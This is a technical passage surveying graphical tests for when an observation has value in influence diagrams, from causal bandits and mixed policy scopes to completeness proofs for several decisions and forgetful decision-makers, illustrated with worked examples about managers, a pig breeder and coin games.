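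Both proofs use very special models, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that a model can lack an observation incentive that its graph permits. It suggests that Meek's theorem, under which almost all distributions have every dependence the graph permits, could probably be adapted to show that almost all models have the incentive. The traveller's forecast is a counterexample to that suggestion, because it is worthless for half of the combinations of climate and accuracy. An adapted theorem could at most show that the forecast almost always changes the expected payoffs of her options, not that it changes which option is best.

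The theorem also does not cover analysts who know more than the arrows show. The manager who already has the sales of both shops can ignore the accountant's estimate of the total, although plain d-separation classifies the estimate as requisite. She can rule out the exclusive-or model for that graph because total sales in that model are not the sum of the two shops' sales.

### One model for all the observations

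The construction produces a separate model for each observation, but a single model can make all the requisite observations valuable at once. In the graph with two surveys, let the market have two independent features, demand at home and demand abroad, with the first survey revealing demand at home and the second revealing demand abroad. The company decides separately whether to launch in each place, and earns 1 for each decision that matches demand there. Each survey is then worth 0.5 to a company that has the other. The same method works for any graph with one decision. Each node's value becomes a list of its values in the separate models, and the payoffs are summed.

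Lee and Bareinboim, in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020), asked for a single model of this kind from the start. Their setting has one payoff and any number of decisions. They call a set of decisions and observations non-redundant if there is a model, and a policy in it, such that dropping any of the decisions or observations changes the expected payoff. They proved that this is true exactly when two conditions hold for every decision:

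- The decision is upstream of the payoff.
- Each of its observations is d-connected to the payoff given its other observations, after the arrows out of the decision are deleted.

With one decision and one payoff, these conditions are equivalent to the test. But they characterize a weaker property than having value, because the policy doesn't have to be a good one. Lee and Bareinboim compare a policy with a cut-down version that ignores one observation but makes each choice as often as before, given the remaining observations. A traveller who follows the forecast in the sunny place earns 0.8. The forecast is fine 74% of the time, so the cut-down policy hikes with probability 0.74 whatever the forecast is, and earns 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.69. The payoffs differ, so the forecast isn't redundant in this sense. It is still worthless to her, because she can earn 0.9 by always hiking.

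Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge the earlier work on single decisions in a footnote. The 2021 paper credits them, as well as Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim, with discovering the completeness result independently. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved an analogous theorem in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020). Carey and colleagues cite Lee and Bareinboim as well as the 2021 paper for the theorem about value and the exclusive-or construction.

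## Choosing which variables to set and which to observe, 2018 to today

In the graphs so far, the variables the decision-maker controls were fixed, and only what she observed could vary. Often she can also choose which variables to control, and controlling more of them can leave her worse off. Suppose H is a hidden fair coin flip, 0 or 1, a variable D copies H unless she sets it, and her utility U is 1 if D equals H and 0 otherwise. She always gets 1 if she leaves D alone, but averages 0.5 if she sets D without seeing H, whichever value she picks.

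A head office can make this mistake when it takes over the stock orders (D) of a shop manager who knows what local customers want (H). Taking over D cuts the arrow H → D, and the head office can't replace it with an information link because it can't see H. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the head office places the orders without an observation the manager had. If it could see H, it could order the same stock as the manager.

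### Bandits whose arms set variables

In a multi-armed bandit, a player chooses one of several arms in every round and gets a random payoff. She doesn't know which arm has the highest average payoff, so she has to find out by playing. Her regret is the expected total payoff she loses compared with playing the best arm in every round.

In Lee and Bareinboim's *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), each arm sets some of the variables in a graph to particular values and leaves the rest alone. The player knows the graph, including which variables share hidden causes, but not the probabilities. She can set each yes/no variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, so four such variables give 3⁴ = 81 arms.

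Some of these arms are duplicates. In the graph A → D → U, A affects U only through D, so someone who sets D gains nothing by setting A too. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a minimal intervention set if no smaller part of it is guaranteed by the graph to give the same expected payoff. A set is minimal if each of its variables still has a directed path to U after all arrows into those variables are deleted. In this graph the minimal sets are {A}, {D} and the empty set, which means setting nothing.

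Other arms can never be the best. Lee and Bareinboim call a minimal set possibly optimal if there is a compatible model in which its best arm beats the best arm of every other minimal set. In A → D → U, this depends on the hidden common causes:

| Hidden common causes | Possibly optimal sets |
|---|---|
| None | {D} |
| One of A and U | {D}, the empty set |
| One of D and U | {D}, {A} |
| One of A and U, and one of D and U | {D}, {A}, the empty set |

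In the graph where H is a hidden common cause of D and U only, leaving A alone gives a weighted average of the expected rewards from setting A to each of its values, so setting A to its best value is at least as good. Setting D can be worse than setting A. For example, suppose H is a fair coin toss, A is also a fair coin toss when left alone, D copies H when A is 0 and reverses it when A is 1, and U is 1 if D equals H and 0 otherwise. Setting A to 0 gives an expected reward of 1, while leaving everything alone or setting D gives 0.5.

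If U shares no hidden cause with any variable upstream of it, the only possibly optimal set is the set of U's parents. For other graphs, Lee and Bareinboim use a construction that starts from U and ignores everything that isn't upstream of U:

1. Start a territory that contains only U.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the territory, and every variable downstream of a member. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
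3. The border consists of the parents of the territory that lie outside it.

A set of variables is possibly optimal exactly when it equals the border of the graph that remains after deleting all arrows into those variables, including arrows from hidden causes. If D and U have a hidden common cause, for example, the territory is {D, U} and the border is {A}, so {A} is possibly optimal and the empty set is not. Deleting the arrows into D shrinks the territory to {U} and makes {D} the border, so {D} is also possibly optimal.

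The construction works because no hidden cause connects the territory to anything outside it. The rest of the graph affects U only through the border, so fixing the border at its best values is at least as good as leaving it alone. Inside the territory, a hidden cause may coordinate a variable with U, as H coordinates D with U in the opening example, and setting that variable would break that coordination.

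Lee and Bareinboim also give an algorithm that lists exactly the possibly optimal sets. They simulated three problems with yes/no variables, 300 times each, and compared players who considered only possibly optimal sets, all minimal sets, all sets, or only the arms that set every variable at once. The table gives the average regret, with the number of arms in brackets.

| Problem | Possibly optimal sets | Minimal sets | All sets | Every variable at once |
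|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, no hidden common causes, 1,000 rounds | 3.0 (4) | 48.0 (49) | 72 (81) | 12 (16) |
| A → D → U with a hidden common cause of D and U, 1,000 rounds | 16.1 (4) | 21.4 (5) | 42.9 (9) | 272.1 (4) |
| Five variables with hidden common causes, 10,000 rounds | 91.4 (16) | 472.4 (75) | 1,469.0 (243) | 2,784.8 (32) |

The figures for the problem without hidden causes come from the learning algorithm kl-UCB, and the others from Thompson sampling. Where there were hidden common causes, the best arm wasn't among the options of the player who set every variable at once, so her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For the other players, regret was roughly proportional to the number of inferior arms. In the five-variable problem, the player who considered all sets had about 16 times as many inferior arms (242 instead of 15) and about 16 times the regret.

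Lee and Bareinboim chose the probabilities in these problems, so the table doesn't show how often control backfires in practice. They acknowledge that setting every variable at once can involve fewer arms and have lower regret in some models, but the player can't know beforehand whether she has one of those models. All the savings depend on having the right graph. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*, a 2018 follow-up by Lee and Bareinboim, covers graphs in which the player can't set some variables.

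### Scopes

A player in these bandits sets variables to fixed values without observing anything first. In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim let each controlled variable respond to observations. A mixed policy scope lists the variables the player controls and, for each one, the variables the player may observe when setting it. Variables the player doesn't control behave as they naturally would, and the links from observed to controlled variables must not create a cycle in the graph. Choosing one scope for a graph produces an influence diagram.

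In their main example, the arrows are X → D₂, D₁ → D₂, X → U and D₂ → U. A hidden coin H₁ affects X and D₁, and another hidden coin H₂ affects D₂ and U. The decision-maker can control D₁, D₂, both or neither. If controlled, D₁ can respond to X or not, and D₂ can respond to X, D₁, both or neither. This gives 15 scopes.

In one compatible model, X copies H₁. Without intervention, D₁ also copies H₁, but with a 20% error rate, and D₂ equals H₂ if D₁ and X agree and the opposite of H₂ if they don't. U is 1 if D₂ equals H₂ or X is 1.

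| What the decision-maker controls | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| D₁ and D₂, with all the available observations | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0.9 |
| D₁ only, after seeing X | 1 |

If she controls D₁ alone, she can set it equal to X, and then D₂ always matches H₂. If she controls D₂, it can match H₂ only by luck, because she doesn't see H₂. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, the usual approach is to control and observe everything possible. In this model, an agent that does so can't earn more than 0.75 however much it learns.

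Lee and Bareinboim rank one scope at least as high as another if its best policy does at least as well in every compatible model. The ranking is partial, because many pairs of scopes each do better than the other in some model. Two kinds of change never move a scope down the ranking. One is to add an observation to a variable that the decision-maker already controls. The other is to take control of a new variable D with observations Z, provided that

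- D and its descendants are not in Z, and neither is anything upstream of which D lies;
- Z and the decisions it determines block every path from D to U that starts with an arrow into D.

Under these conditions, she can imitate the natural behaviour of D by looking at Z and picking a value for D at random, with the probabilities that D would naturally have given Z. Her expected utility is then the same as if she had left D alone, so her best rule does at least as well. In the example with 15 scopes, X blocks the path D₁ ← H₁ → X → U, so taking control of D₁ while seeing X is safe. In the opening example, nothing blocks the path D ← H → U, so this argument does not apply.

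Only two of the 15 scopes are worth trying: setting D₁ after observing X, and setting D₂ after observing X. Each of the others either includes something unnecessary or can never do better than both of these.

A variable downstream of the payoff can still be useful to observe. If the payoff U affects D₁ and D₁ affects X, nobody can normally see X before the payoff. But a decision-maker who sets D₁ herself removes the arrow U → D₁, so X no longer depends on U and she can use X to choose D₂.

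Lee and Bareinboim give no test for scopes that is exact, as the 2018 test is. Their conditions are sufficient to rule out a scope, but they don't prove that the conditions are necessary, so a search that applies them to each scope may keep some that are never the best.

### Observations that only help to coordinate

A scope can also contain observations that aren't needed for a best policy. Suppose the two managers choosing between a spring and an autumn launch both see the same coin toss, X, but not each other's choices. The arrows are X → D₁, X → D₂, D₁ → U and D₂ → U. The test for requisite observations keeps both information links because X is connected to the profit, U, through the other manager's choice. If one manager follows the coin, the other gains by seeing it.

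But together they can do without it. If their rules are π₁ and π₂, the expected profit is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1(x),\pi_2(x)] \;\le\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1(x),\pi_2(x)].$$

Let *x*\* be the result that gives the largest term. Both managers can act as if the coin had landed on *x*\*, without looking at it. An analyst who removes one link at a time, as in the minimal reduction, can't discover this, because she has to remove both links together.

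Lee and Bareinboim's Theorem 2 generalises this argument. There is always a deterministic best policy, so anyone who knows that policy and a decision's observations can work out the decision. The set of variables implied by a set Z, written ⌈Z⌉, starts with the members of Z and repeatedly adds any decision whose observations are all in the set, until no more qualify. A decision without observations is in ⌈Z⌉ for every Z, even the empty set. Treating the implied variables as known can block more paths, just as Shachter's algorithm can block more paths by treating a total as known when it is the exact sum of two observed numbers.

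The theorem applies to scopes that have already passed Lee and Bareinboim's simpler test for redundancy. It uses four sets:

- **D** contains the decisions that will lose observations.
- **R** contains the variables to remove from their observations, and possibly other variables.
- **K** contains the observations of **D** that are in neither **D** nor **R**, which the decisions keep.
- **H** contains hidden variables, and can be empty.

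Let O_D be the observations of a decision D, and let Π be the added nodes that represent decision rules, as in the definition of solubility. The variables in **D**, **R** and **K** must have an order ≺ that satisfies three conditions. The subscript ≺X restricts a set to its members that come before X in this order.

1. Given the choices at **D** and the kept observations, U doesn't depend on the rules behind those choices:
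$$U \perp \Pi_{\mathbf D} \mid \lceil \mathbf D \cup \mathbf K \rceil.$$
2. Each kept observation X depends on earlier decisions in **D** only through the choices made there, and given what comes before it, X is independent of the earlier members of **R** and of **H**:
$$X \perp \Pi_{\mathbf D_{\prec X}},\, \mathbf R_{\prec X},\, \mathbf H \mid \lceil (\mathbf D \cup \mathbf K)_{\prec X} \rceil \quad \text{for every } X \in \mathbf K.$$
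3. The variables before each D in **D** include all of O_D and none of D's descendants.

Under these conditions, the analyst can write the expected payoff as an average over the values of **R** and **H**, where those values affect the choices but nothing else that matters to U. As with the coin, the average can't exceed its largest term. The decision-maker can therefore replace each removed variable with an imagined best value, as long as she can work out that value from what she still sees.

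A further condition makes sure that she can. For each variable R in **R**, find a smallest set V_R of earlier variables and members of **H** that makes R independent of the rest of them. Start with a set T, add the decisions it implies, and add each R whose V_R contains nothing outside the set except hidden variables. Repeat until there is nothing to add, and call the result fix(T). The condition is

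$$\mathrm{fix}(O_D \setminus \mathbf R) \supseteq O_D \quad \text{for every } D \in \mathbf D.$$

If it holds, removing **R** from the observations of every decision in **D** leaves the best expected payoff unchanged.

### A choice that nobody needs to recall

The theorem settles the case of the second manager who sees the first one's choice, where the link D₁ → D₂ is requisite but worthless. The other arrows are D₁ → U and D₂ → U. Carey and colleagues apply the theorem to this graph with **D** = {D₂}, **R** = {D₁}, no kept observations, no hidden variables, and the order D₁, D₂:

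1. The first manager observes nothing, so his choice is implied by any set, and ⌈{D₂}⌉ = {D₁, D₂}. D₂ blocks the path Π₂ → D₂ → U. On the path Π₂ → D₂ ← D₁ → U, D₂ is an open collider, but D₁ blocks the path. The first condition therefore holds. Without the implied variable, this path would be active.
2. There are no kept observations, so the second condition requires nothing.
3. The only variable before D₂ is D₁. It is the second manager's only observation, and it isn't downstream of her choice.
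4. Without her view of D₁, she observes nothing. But the empty set already implies D₁, so fix(∅) contains everything she used to observe.

The link is therefore worthless in every compatible model. The argument would fail if the first manager saw something that the second didn't, because his choice would no longer be implied by the empty set, and she could learn from his choice what he had seen.

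In another example from the 2020 paper, removing one observation allows the removal of the next. In terms of the managers, the first hears some gossip, X₁, and chooses a season. The second sees market research, X₂, and a report, X₃, which depends on the gossip, the research and the first manager's choice. The profit depends on both choices and on the research. The test for requisite observations keeps every link. But the first manager doesn't need the gossip, because he can act as if it always had its best value, which fixes his choice. The second manager then needs only the research, because with the gossip and his choice fixed, she can imagine the best report for each result of the research.

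Researchers don't yet know whether the theorem finds every observation that is worthless in all models of a graph with several decisions.

### Learning which scope is best

Later work mostly concerns agents that don't know the probabilities and have to learn them. Zhang and Bareinboim's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes* develops algorithms for learning by trial. Its motivating example is combination therapy, in which doctors treat one disease with several methods, such as surgery, medication and behavioural therapy, and have to decide which to use and what information to base each choice on.

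Bayesian optimisation is for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* adds a causal graph, which in one problem reduces 200 dimensions to two. Its interventions set variables to fixed values that don't depend on observations. *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (Arsenyan, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) adds observations by searching over scopes.

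Their argument for doing so uses the same graph as Lee and Bareinboim's example with 15 scopes. H₁ and H₂ are random numbers between −1 and 1. By default, X and D₁ both equal H₁, and D₂ equals H₂ multiplied by *e* to the power −(D₁ + X)². U is H₂D₂ + X. An agent that controls only D₁ and sets it to −X makes D₂ equal to H₂, and earns 1/3 on average. An agent that can't use X earns less than 1/4 on average. An agent that sees X but always controls both D₁ and D₂ averages 0, because its choice of D₂ can't depend on H₂. Over *T* rounds, the agent that can't use X falls behind the first agent by at least *T*/12 on average, and the agent that controls both variables falls behind by *T*/3.

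Arsenyan and colleagues' algorithm lists the possibly optimal scopes, then treats each one as an arm of a bandit and runs a separate Bayesian optimiser within it. The agent can't safely drop any of these scopes, since each is the best in some model that fits the graph. The time needed to list them grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arsenyan and colleagues prove upper bounds on the regret under assumptions about how smoothly the payoff varies, and report that in their experiments the regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

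*The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) is about finding the smallest set of options to search when an arm sets a variable to a function of other variables instead of a fixed value, as when a website recommends content according to a user's age and occupation. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call choosing where to intervene and what to observe "mixed policy learning", and treat it as a separate learning task from others such as imitating an expert or combining old data with new experiments.

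## Proving the test complete for several decisions, 2022

Lee and Bareinboim's examples show that the test for requisite observations can keep worthless links when a graph has several decisions. In each of them, either the worthless link starts at a decision or the graph is not soluble. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved in 2022 that the test makes no such mistake otherwise. If a soluble graph has a link from a chance variable X to a decision D, then

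$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) > 0 \text{ in some compatible model} \iff X \to D \text{ is in the minimal reduction.}$$

Nilsson and Lauritzen had proved the left-to-right direction, soundness, in 2000. The proof of the other direction, completeness, made this the first graphical test proved complete for more than one decision.

The pig breeder with full records has a soluble graph, and the reduction removes none of its links. By the theorem, for every test result and every later injection, there is a model with the same arrows in which remembering that result helps her decide on that injection, so she can't drop any result from her records based on the arrows alone.

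### A later decision can undo the construction

Suppose a company's board asks about demand in one of two markets, home or abroad, with equal probability. X is the market it asks about. The first manager reads the question and commissions a survey of one market (D). The second manager reads the question, the name of the surveyed market (V) and the result (W), then writes a report (D′). Q is demand in the two markets, and U is what the managers earn.

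Carey and colleagues explain the theorem using a graph with this layout: X → D → V → D′ → U, V → W ← Q → U, W → D′, X → D′ and X → U.

Every information link in the graph is requisite. X has a direct arrow to U. The path V → W ← Q → U is active for the second manager because she sees W, and W ← Q → U is also active. The minimal reduction is therefore the whole graph, and the theorem implies that X can have value for the first manager.

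The construction for one decision doesn't show this. It would use the info path X → U and the control path D → V → D′ → U. X would be a fair coin toss, the nodes on the control path would copy D, and U would be 1 if the value from D′ equals X. But D′ is a decision, so the model can't stipulate that it copies V. The second manager, who chooses D′, has read the question and can name the right market whatever the first manager did. The managers earn 1 whether or not the first manager reads the question, so X has no value to him in this model.

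A graph in which she doesn't read the question wouldn't help, because it isn't soluble. Her observation V is downstream of the collider D, so observing it opens the path Π → D ← X → U, where Π is the first manager's rule. She would then need to know his rule to interpret V as evidence about the question. Solubility therefore requires her to read the question here, and because she reads it, he doesn't need to.

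### Paying for a claim that she can back up

The fix is to reward the second manager for something she can do reliably only if she passes on the first manager's choice. Demand in each market is high or low with equal probability, independently of the other, so Q holds two random bits. The survey reveals the bit for the market the first manager picked. The report names a market and states whether demand there is high. The managers earn 1 if that statement is true, and another 1 if the report names the market the board asked about.

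If the first manager reads the question, he surveys the right market, she reports the result, and they earn 2. If he doesn't read it, he picks the right market half the time, and her options are as follows.

| Market surveyed | Market she names | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| The one the board asked about | The surveyed one | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The other one | The surveyed one | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| The other one | The one the board asked about, guessing demand | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

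When he picks the wrong market, her best choice is to name the right one and guess. The managers therefore earn at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 without the link X → D. Letting him read the question is worth 2 − 1.75 = 0.25.

Van Merwijk and colleagues only state that the total without X is below 2, which is all the theorem needs. In their informal solution, the second manager always names the surveyed market. With equal payments, she would do that only when he had surveyed the right one. If a true statement about demand earns *a* instead of 1, naming the surveyed market always is best for her when *a* is at least 2. The first manager's view of the question is worth

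$$\min\left(\frac{a}{4},\,\frac12\right).$$

At *a* = 0 this is zero, which is the failed construction again.

Q needs two bits for this to work. If there were only one bit and the survey always revealed it, she could state it correctly and name the right market whatever he had chosen. She could also do so if she saw demand in both markets. In the model, X is valuable because she can back up exactly one claim and he chooses which one.

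X also has value in some more ordinary models of a graph this small. Suppose the first manager chooses between a cautious and a strict survey of a single market, and the second decides whether to launch. With equal probability, X means either that a good market pays 100 and a bad one loses 60, or that a good one pays 60 and a bad one loses 100. If the first manager knows X, he picks the cautious survey in the first case and the strict one in the second, and the company earns 35 or 15, for an average of 25. If he doesn't, either survey gives an average of 20. Knowing X is worth 5 to him, even though the second manager always knows it. But a proof has to provide a model for every soluble graph, and the construction with bits can be repeated for any number of later decisions.

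### A tree of systems

Van Merwijk and colleagues use the term "system" for the paths that make one observation valuable. A system consists of the info path, the control path and, for each collider on the info path, a shortest directed path from the collider to the decision. The decision-maker learns what she needs to know about each collider through its path to the decision.

In the example, the system for X → D has the control path D → V → D′ → U. This path includes another information link, V → D′, and the second manager needs a reason to pass V on. That link therefore has its own system, with the info path V → W ← Q → U and the control path D′ → U. The payment for a true statement belongs to this system, and the payment for naming the right market belongs to the system for X → D.

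In general, the construction starts with a system for X → D. Whenever a path in a system runs through an information link into another decision, the construction adds a system for that link. The systems form a tree, with the one for X → D at the root and each other system attached to the path that required it.

The proof uses the minimal reduction here because a system exists only for a requisite link, so every link that a path runs through must be requisite too. In the gossip graph, a first manager reads Y and a second hears a distorted version, X. The only info path from Y to the profit goes through the link X → D₂. X is non-requisite for the second manager, so that link has no system, and no payoff could force her to act on what she heard.

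Solubility guarantees that the tree is finite. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that in a soluble graph, any further link on a system's paths leads to a decision downstream of that system's own decision. The construction therefore keeps moving to later decisions, of which there are finitely many. They also prove that no other decision can lie between the observation and the last fork on the info path, except when the observation is itself a decision. If one did, its rule would matter to the later decision-maker, and the graph wouldn't be soluble. So no other decision can alter the random bits before she observes them.

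### Copying nodes without changing the answer

A node may have to carry different information in different systems. Suppose the second manager's report, R, goes to a director who writes the final statement to the board (D″). The link R → D″ is then on the control paths of both managers' systems. On the first manager's path, R has to carry the market he picked, and on the second manager's path, it has to carry her whole report, a market and a level of demand. The construction is easier to analyse if each path has its own copy of R.

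Van Merwijk and colleagues make such copies with what they call homomorphisms of influence diagrams. A homomorphism matches each node of a new graph to a node of the original, under four conditions:

- Matching nodes are of the same type: chance, decision or utility.
- Each arrow in the new graph corresponds to an arrow in the original, or joins two copies of the same node.
- If the original has a link from N to D, every copy of N has a link to every copy of D.
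- Any two copies of the same decision have an arrow between them.

The first two conditions make it possible to convert a model on the new graph into one on the original graph. Each original node holds the list of its copies' values, and each original utility is the sum of its copies. The other two conditions ensure that the decision-makers have the same information in both graphs, so each policy on one corresponds to exactly one policy on the other, with the same expected utility.

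For example, take the graph of a single survey, S → X → D → U ← S. Replace X with two copies, X₁ and X₂, and add an arrow X₁ → X₂. Let S have two random yes/no features, let X₁ be a coin toss that picks one of them, and let X₂ be the value of the feature it picked. The decision-maker names a feature and its value, and earns 1 if she is right. If she sees both copies, she is always right. If she sees only X₂, she knows the value but not which feature it belongs to, so she is right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which makes X₁ worth 0.25.

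In the original graph, X is now the pair of the feature's name and its value. Removing the link X → D takes away both, and she is then right only half the time, so X has value 0.5. In general, removing a link from the original removes all its copies, which lowers the best expected payoff at least as much as removing one copy. So if a copy of X has value for a copy of D in the new graph, X has value for D in the original. This is the property of homomorphisms that the proof uses. The same kind of copying explains why van Merwijk and colleagues can draw V and W from the two managers' graph as a single node that holds both the index and the bit.

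Homomorphisms can also delete nodes, as well as arrows into chance and utility nodes. A model on the original graph can reproduce these deletions by holding the deleted node constant or by making a node ignore one of its parents. Information links have to stay, because a model can't make a decision-maker ignore what she sees.

The proof prepares the graph in four steps:

1. Build a tree of systems for X → D from links in the minimal reduction.
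2. Copy each node once for each place it has in the tree. Each system then has its own utility node, and no node has to carry two unrelated messages.
3. If an info path starts with an arrow into its observation, as in X ← Q → U, copy the observation to get X → O ← Q → U. X can then carry the message from the rest of the tree, while O carries the random bit.
4. Delete the arrows into chance and utility nodes that touch the tree without being on any of its paths. Otherwise one system could leak information into another.

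Van Merwijk and colleagues call the result a normal form tree. A sequence of homomorphisms is itself a homomorphism, so any value of information in the final graph also exists in the original. Homomorphisms also preserve solubility, so the final graph can still be solved from the last decision to the first.

### Working back from the last decision

In the normal form, the probabilities follow the pattern of the two managers. If an info path leads from its observation to the utility along the arrows, the system gives a reward when the value that arrives along the control path equals the observation. If the path has a collider, the system uses a random string with one bit for each message that the decision-maker might have to pass on. The string has two bits for two markets, and the string that checks the director's copy has four bits because he has to pass on one of four possible reports.

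The message determines which bit of the string appears at the first collider. Any further colliders hold bitwise exclusive-ors of whole strings. Suppose the info path is V → W₁ ← F → W₂ ← Q → U, where F and Q are two-bit strings, W₁ is the bit of F at position V, and W₂ is F ⊕ Q. If V is the second position, F is 10 and Q is 11, then the decision-maker sees W₁ = 0 and W₂ = 01. She combines W₁ with the second bit of W₂ to get 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, the second bit of Q. She can't recover the first bit of Q this way, because she doesn't see the first bit of F.

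Two lemmas establish that this holds in general:

- What a decision-maker sees outside her own system and the systems below it in the tree tells her nothing more about her system's random bits. The proof checks every path by which such information could reach her and shows that her observations block it.
- The observations from the systems below don't help her either. Whatever she sees, the number of ways to fill in the hidden strings is the same whether a bit she isn't entitled to is 0 or 1. She therefore knows the bit at the position given by her message, and every other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

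The last step is backward induction, starting with the final decision-maker. Her system guarantees its payoff only if she reports her message together with the matching bit. If she does, the decision before hers reaches the payoff unchanged, so its system also guarantees its payoff only if that decision-maker passes on the right message. Repeating this leads back to D, whose system guarantees its payoff only if D equals X.

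If everyone does this, all the systems give their full reward at the same time, so an optimal policy must obtain every reward with certainty. The second manager gains by naming a market that her colleague didn't survey only if he has picked the wrong one, which never happens under an optimal policy. Without the link X → D, the first decision-maker's other observations leave X equally likely to be 0 or 1, so at least one system must sometimes fail to give its reward. X therefore has value.

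These models, like those for one decision, can be far from realistic, because each further decision may need longer strings to check it. An analyst who knows that every variable in her problem takes only two values can rule out most of them, and the theorem does not guarantee that X has value in any of the rest.

### The test in software, and where the theorem stops

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to an AI system that receives suggestions from a human. They also added it to pycid, an open-source Python library whose earlier version of the test handled only graphs with one decision. According to the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page, a user can enter a graph as a list of arrows, check graphical criteria for incentives, add probabilities and payoffs, and compute optimal policies. The overview of version 0.8.2 still describes the analysis of incentives as being for single-decision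 diagrams.

The theorem also applies to a variable X that D doesn't see yet. The analyst adds the link X → D and runs the test, provided that the new graph is soluble. Adding a link can make a soluble graph insoluble. For example, if neither manager reads the board's question, letting only the first one read it creates the insoluble graph described above. The theorem then doesn't determine whether reading it can have value for him, but a simple model shows that it can. Suppose the managers earn 1 for naming the right market. He can survey the market the board asked about, and she can name whichever market he surveyed, so they earn 1 instead of 0.5.

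The proof fails for insoluble graphs because an earlier decision may lie on the hidden part of an info path. It also fails because the best rule for a later decision may depend on the earlier rules, which makes it impossible to work backwards.

The theorem also leaves out links from one decision to another, such as the breeder's records of past injections. The reduction keeps these records, but if she follows a fixed rule, she can work out from the test results whether she injected the pig, so the records have no value in any model once she has the results.

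## Decision-makers that forget: partial results since 2024

The breeder's list of past injections is useless while she still has the test results that led to them. If she loses the results but keeps the list, the list can become useful. For example, if her rule in the first month was to inject after a positive test, an injection on the list for that month shows that the first test was positive.

A coin game for two players is the smallest case. The first player sees how a fair coin landed, X, and calls heads or tails, D₁. The second hears his call but doesn't see the coin, and makes her own call, D₂. The payoff U is 1 if her call matches the coin and 0 otherwise, so the arrows are X → D₁ → D₂ → U and X → U. If he calls what he sees and she repeats it, they always earn 1. If she can't hear him, they earn 0.5 on average whatever they do, so hearing his call is worth 0.5. The two players could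 be one person who remembers her first call but has forgotten how the coin landed.

This graph isn't soluble, because the second player observes D₁, the collider on the path Π₁ → D₁ ← X → U, which makes the path active. She has to know the first player's rule to use his call. If he always calls the opposite of what he sees, his call is just as informative, but she has to reverse it. Considering the decisions in the other order doesn't help, because Π₂ → D₂ → U is active given D₁ and X.

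The 2022 theorem by van Merwijk and colleagues doesn't cover the link D₁ → D₂, both because the graph isn't soluble and because D₁ is a decision. Lee and Bareinboim's test for worthless observations doesn't remove the link either. Its first condition fails because the path Π₂ → D₂ ← D₁ ← X → U is active given D₂. Before 2024, someone who wanted to know whether such a link could matter had to find a model by hand.

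*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) introduces a related measure, the value of recall. It compares a game in which a player forgets with the same game after the smallest change that gives the player perfect memory, since a larger change might also reveal things the player never saw. Adding the link D₁ → D₂ restores much less. Suppose a player sees the suit X of a card, can say only "red" or "black" at D₁, and has to name the suit at D₂. She is right a quarter of the time if she remembers nothing, half the time if she remembers the word, and always if she remembers everything. *What You Earn from What You Learn* covers a more extreme kind of forgetting, in which a player can reach the same situation twice and not know whether she has already chosen. Game trees allow this, but an influence diagram can't represent it because each decision has its own node and rule.

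### A theorem about whole graphs

Carey and colleagues found the model for the coin game and then generalised it. Let **D** be the set of all decisions in a graph with one utility node U, and let O_D be the observations of a decision D. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- **A.** D is upstream of U.
- **B.** X is requisite for D, meaning that
$$X \not\perp U \mid \{D\} \cup (O_D \setminus \{X\}).$$
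- **C.** The rule at D stays connected to U given all the other decisions and observations and everything they imply:
$$\Pi_D \not\perp U \;\Big|\; \Big\lceil \Big(\mathbf D \cup \bigcup_{D' \in \mathbf D \setminus \{X\}} O_{D'}\Big) \setminus \{X\} \Big\rceil.$$

If A holds for every decision in the graph, and B and C hold for every decision D and every observation X of D, then every information link in the graph has value in some compatible model. (The paper's overview of the proof describes such graphs as incompatible with material observations. This is a slip, because the theorem and its proof establish the opposite.)

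Under Assumption C, someone who knows every choice and everything that any decision-maker saw, apart from X, must still learn something about U from D's rule. If X is itself a decision, this person also lacks whatever only the decision-maker at X saw. In the coin game, with D₁ as the observation, the person knows only D₂, and the path Π₂ → D₂ ← D₁ ← X → U is active. If the first player saw nothing, as with the two managers who choose a season, any set of known variables would imply his choice. D₁ would then block the path, and C would fail.

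The assumptions must hold throughout the graph because, as in the 2022 proof, later decision-makers have to pass a message on, and every link it travels through needs its own info path and control path.

The theorem covers the breeder who sees only the current month's test, if the analyst combines her costs and the sale price into one utility. Each month's test can therefore have value in some model with that graph. With the numbers in the pig example, the first month's test has no value because the best policy is never to inject in that month. The theorem also covers a breeder who sees the current test and her list of past injections but has lost the earlier test results, so every entry on the list can have value.

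The theorem doesn't cover the breeder with full records. Her test results imply her past injections, so C fails for the links from those injections, and the theorem doesn't apply to a graph if C fails for even one link. She can't solve this by deleting the list of injections and applying the theorem to the remaining graph. The list is worthless only while she has the test results, and a test result that has value in a model without the list may have none once the list is restored, because she could work out the result from the injection. The 2022 theorem does settle the question for her test results, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

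### A remembered choice needs something behind it

Suppose the coin game also has an arrow D₁ → U. There are now two possible info paths from D₁ to U, but the construction works with only one. If the proof used D₁ → U, the payoff would be 1 when the second player's call matched the first player's. They could agree on heads beforehand, so she wouldn't need to hear him. If the proof used D₁ ← X → U, the payoff would be 1 when her call matched the coin, and hearing him would be worth 0.5.

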